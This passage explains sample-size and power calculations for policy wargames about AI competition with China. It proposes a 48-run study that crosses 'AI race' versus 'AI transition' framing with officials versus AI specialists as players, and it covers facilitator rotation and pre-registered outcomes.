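Measuring the effect of a briefing or a rule requires more runs than spotting a common outcome, because an organiser has to estimate two rates and compare them. Suppose 30% of groups cooperate under one briefing and 70% under another. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (known as 80% power), using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each briefing:

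[1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.4² ≈ 23.3.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power, 0.5 is the average of the two rates, and 0.4 is the difference between them. Rounding up gives 24 runs per briefing, or 48 in total. (An exact test, which is safer with small samples, would need several more.)

A change from 30% to 70% is very large. To detect a change half that size, from 40% to 60%, the organiser would need about 97 runs per briefing, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

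Existing series are too short for such comparisons. If an organiser split six runs evenly between two briefings, even the most extreme result wouldn't be significant. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six groups cooperate, and in two of them the cooperators are exactly the groups that heard one of the briefings, so a perfect split would occur by chance 10% of the time. Ten runs, as many as Viral Uplift had, could produce a significant result, but with five per briefing the organiser would detect a change in the cooperation rate from 30% to 70% only about 15% of the time, so a finding of "no effect" would be very weak evidence that the briefing made no difference.

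### A study of 48 runs

Forty-eight runs would be enough to test framing and player type together. Half of the groups would be made up of current or former officials and half of AI specialists. The organiser would introduce the scenario as "the AI race" to half of the groups of each type and as "the AI transition" to the rest.

| | "The AI race" | "The AI transition" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 12 runs | 12 runs | 24 |
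| AI specialists | 12 runs | 12 runs | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 48 |

The organiser would compare the 24 runs under one label with the 24 under the other to measure the effect of framing, then regroup the same 48 runs to compare officials with specialists. The organiser would assign the labels to groups at random, but a difference between officials and specialists could still come from differences in age or politics.

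RAND's two-hour format would keep the study manageable. Each group would advise the US president on a Chinese AI programme that is close to catching up, using the same script, role briefs and list of options. The organiser would finalise the text after a few practice runs and leave those runs out of the results. The date would be given as "18 months from now" so that it doesn't pass during the study.

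Each month for a year, the organiser would run one session for each of the four combinations, so that news about AI would affect all four about equally. Four facilitators would each run one session a month and rotate through the combinations, so each would run 12 sessions, three of each combination. A generous or gloomy facilitator would then influence both sides of every comparison equally. Players would hear the label in a recorded introduction, because a facilitator reading it aloud might stress the word "race".

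A week before the session, players would write down how likely they think unsafe AI is to cause a catastrophe, how likely they think China is to keep an agreement, and what they expect a real government to do. These answers could help explain any difference between officials and specialists. If the difference disappeared among players with similar expectations of China, the organiser would have less reason to attribute it to experience in government. The questions might make players think harder about risk, but everyone would answer them, so they wouldn't favour either label.

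Before the first run, the organiser would publish the main outcome to be measured, such as whether a majority of the group votes to offer China mutual limits on AI development with inspections. A vote gives every run a clear result, so nobody has to guess from the notes what the group wanted. The organiser could still report other patterns, presented as ideas for later studies. If any part of the outcome required judgement, two people could classify it independently from transcripts with the label removed.

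Players would also privately write down a first recommendation after the introduction, before any discussion. With ten players per run, this would produce 480 answers. If players in the same session were no more alike at that point than players in different sessions, the study could detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between the two labels. It might therefore show that a label moderately changes first reactions, even if the 48 group votes were too few to show whether that change lasted through the discussion.

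The total is feasible, since it is slightly below the 52 runs that RAND completed in about a year, and 960 player hours is well below RAND's 1,400. But RAND's runs covered nine scenarios, and this study would need nearly five times as many runs of a single scenario as Viral Uplift had.

Finding officials would be harder, because twenty-four groups of ten require 240 of them, each playing only once. The four Robot Insurgency runs averaged about four officials each, so RAND would have needed about 56 runs to include 240. Shamir and colleagues had more encouraging numbers, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three European sessions. Groups of five would require only 120 officials and produce the same number of votes, but they would have fewer roles and perhaps less disagreement.

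The study would be much weaker at showing whether the label affects officials and specialists differently. That requires comparing the label's effect in the two groups, with each effect estimated from 12 runs per label. If opinion were about evenly split, the standard error of the difference would be √(4 × 0.25/12), or about 29 percentage points, so the two effects would have to differ by about 57 points to be statistically significant. Detecting a 40-point difference with 80% power would take about four times as many runs, or around 190 in total. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, so a large organisation could probably do this, but only by devoting much of its programme to one scenario.
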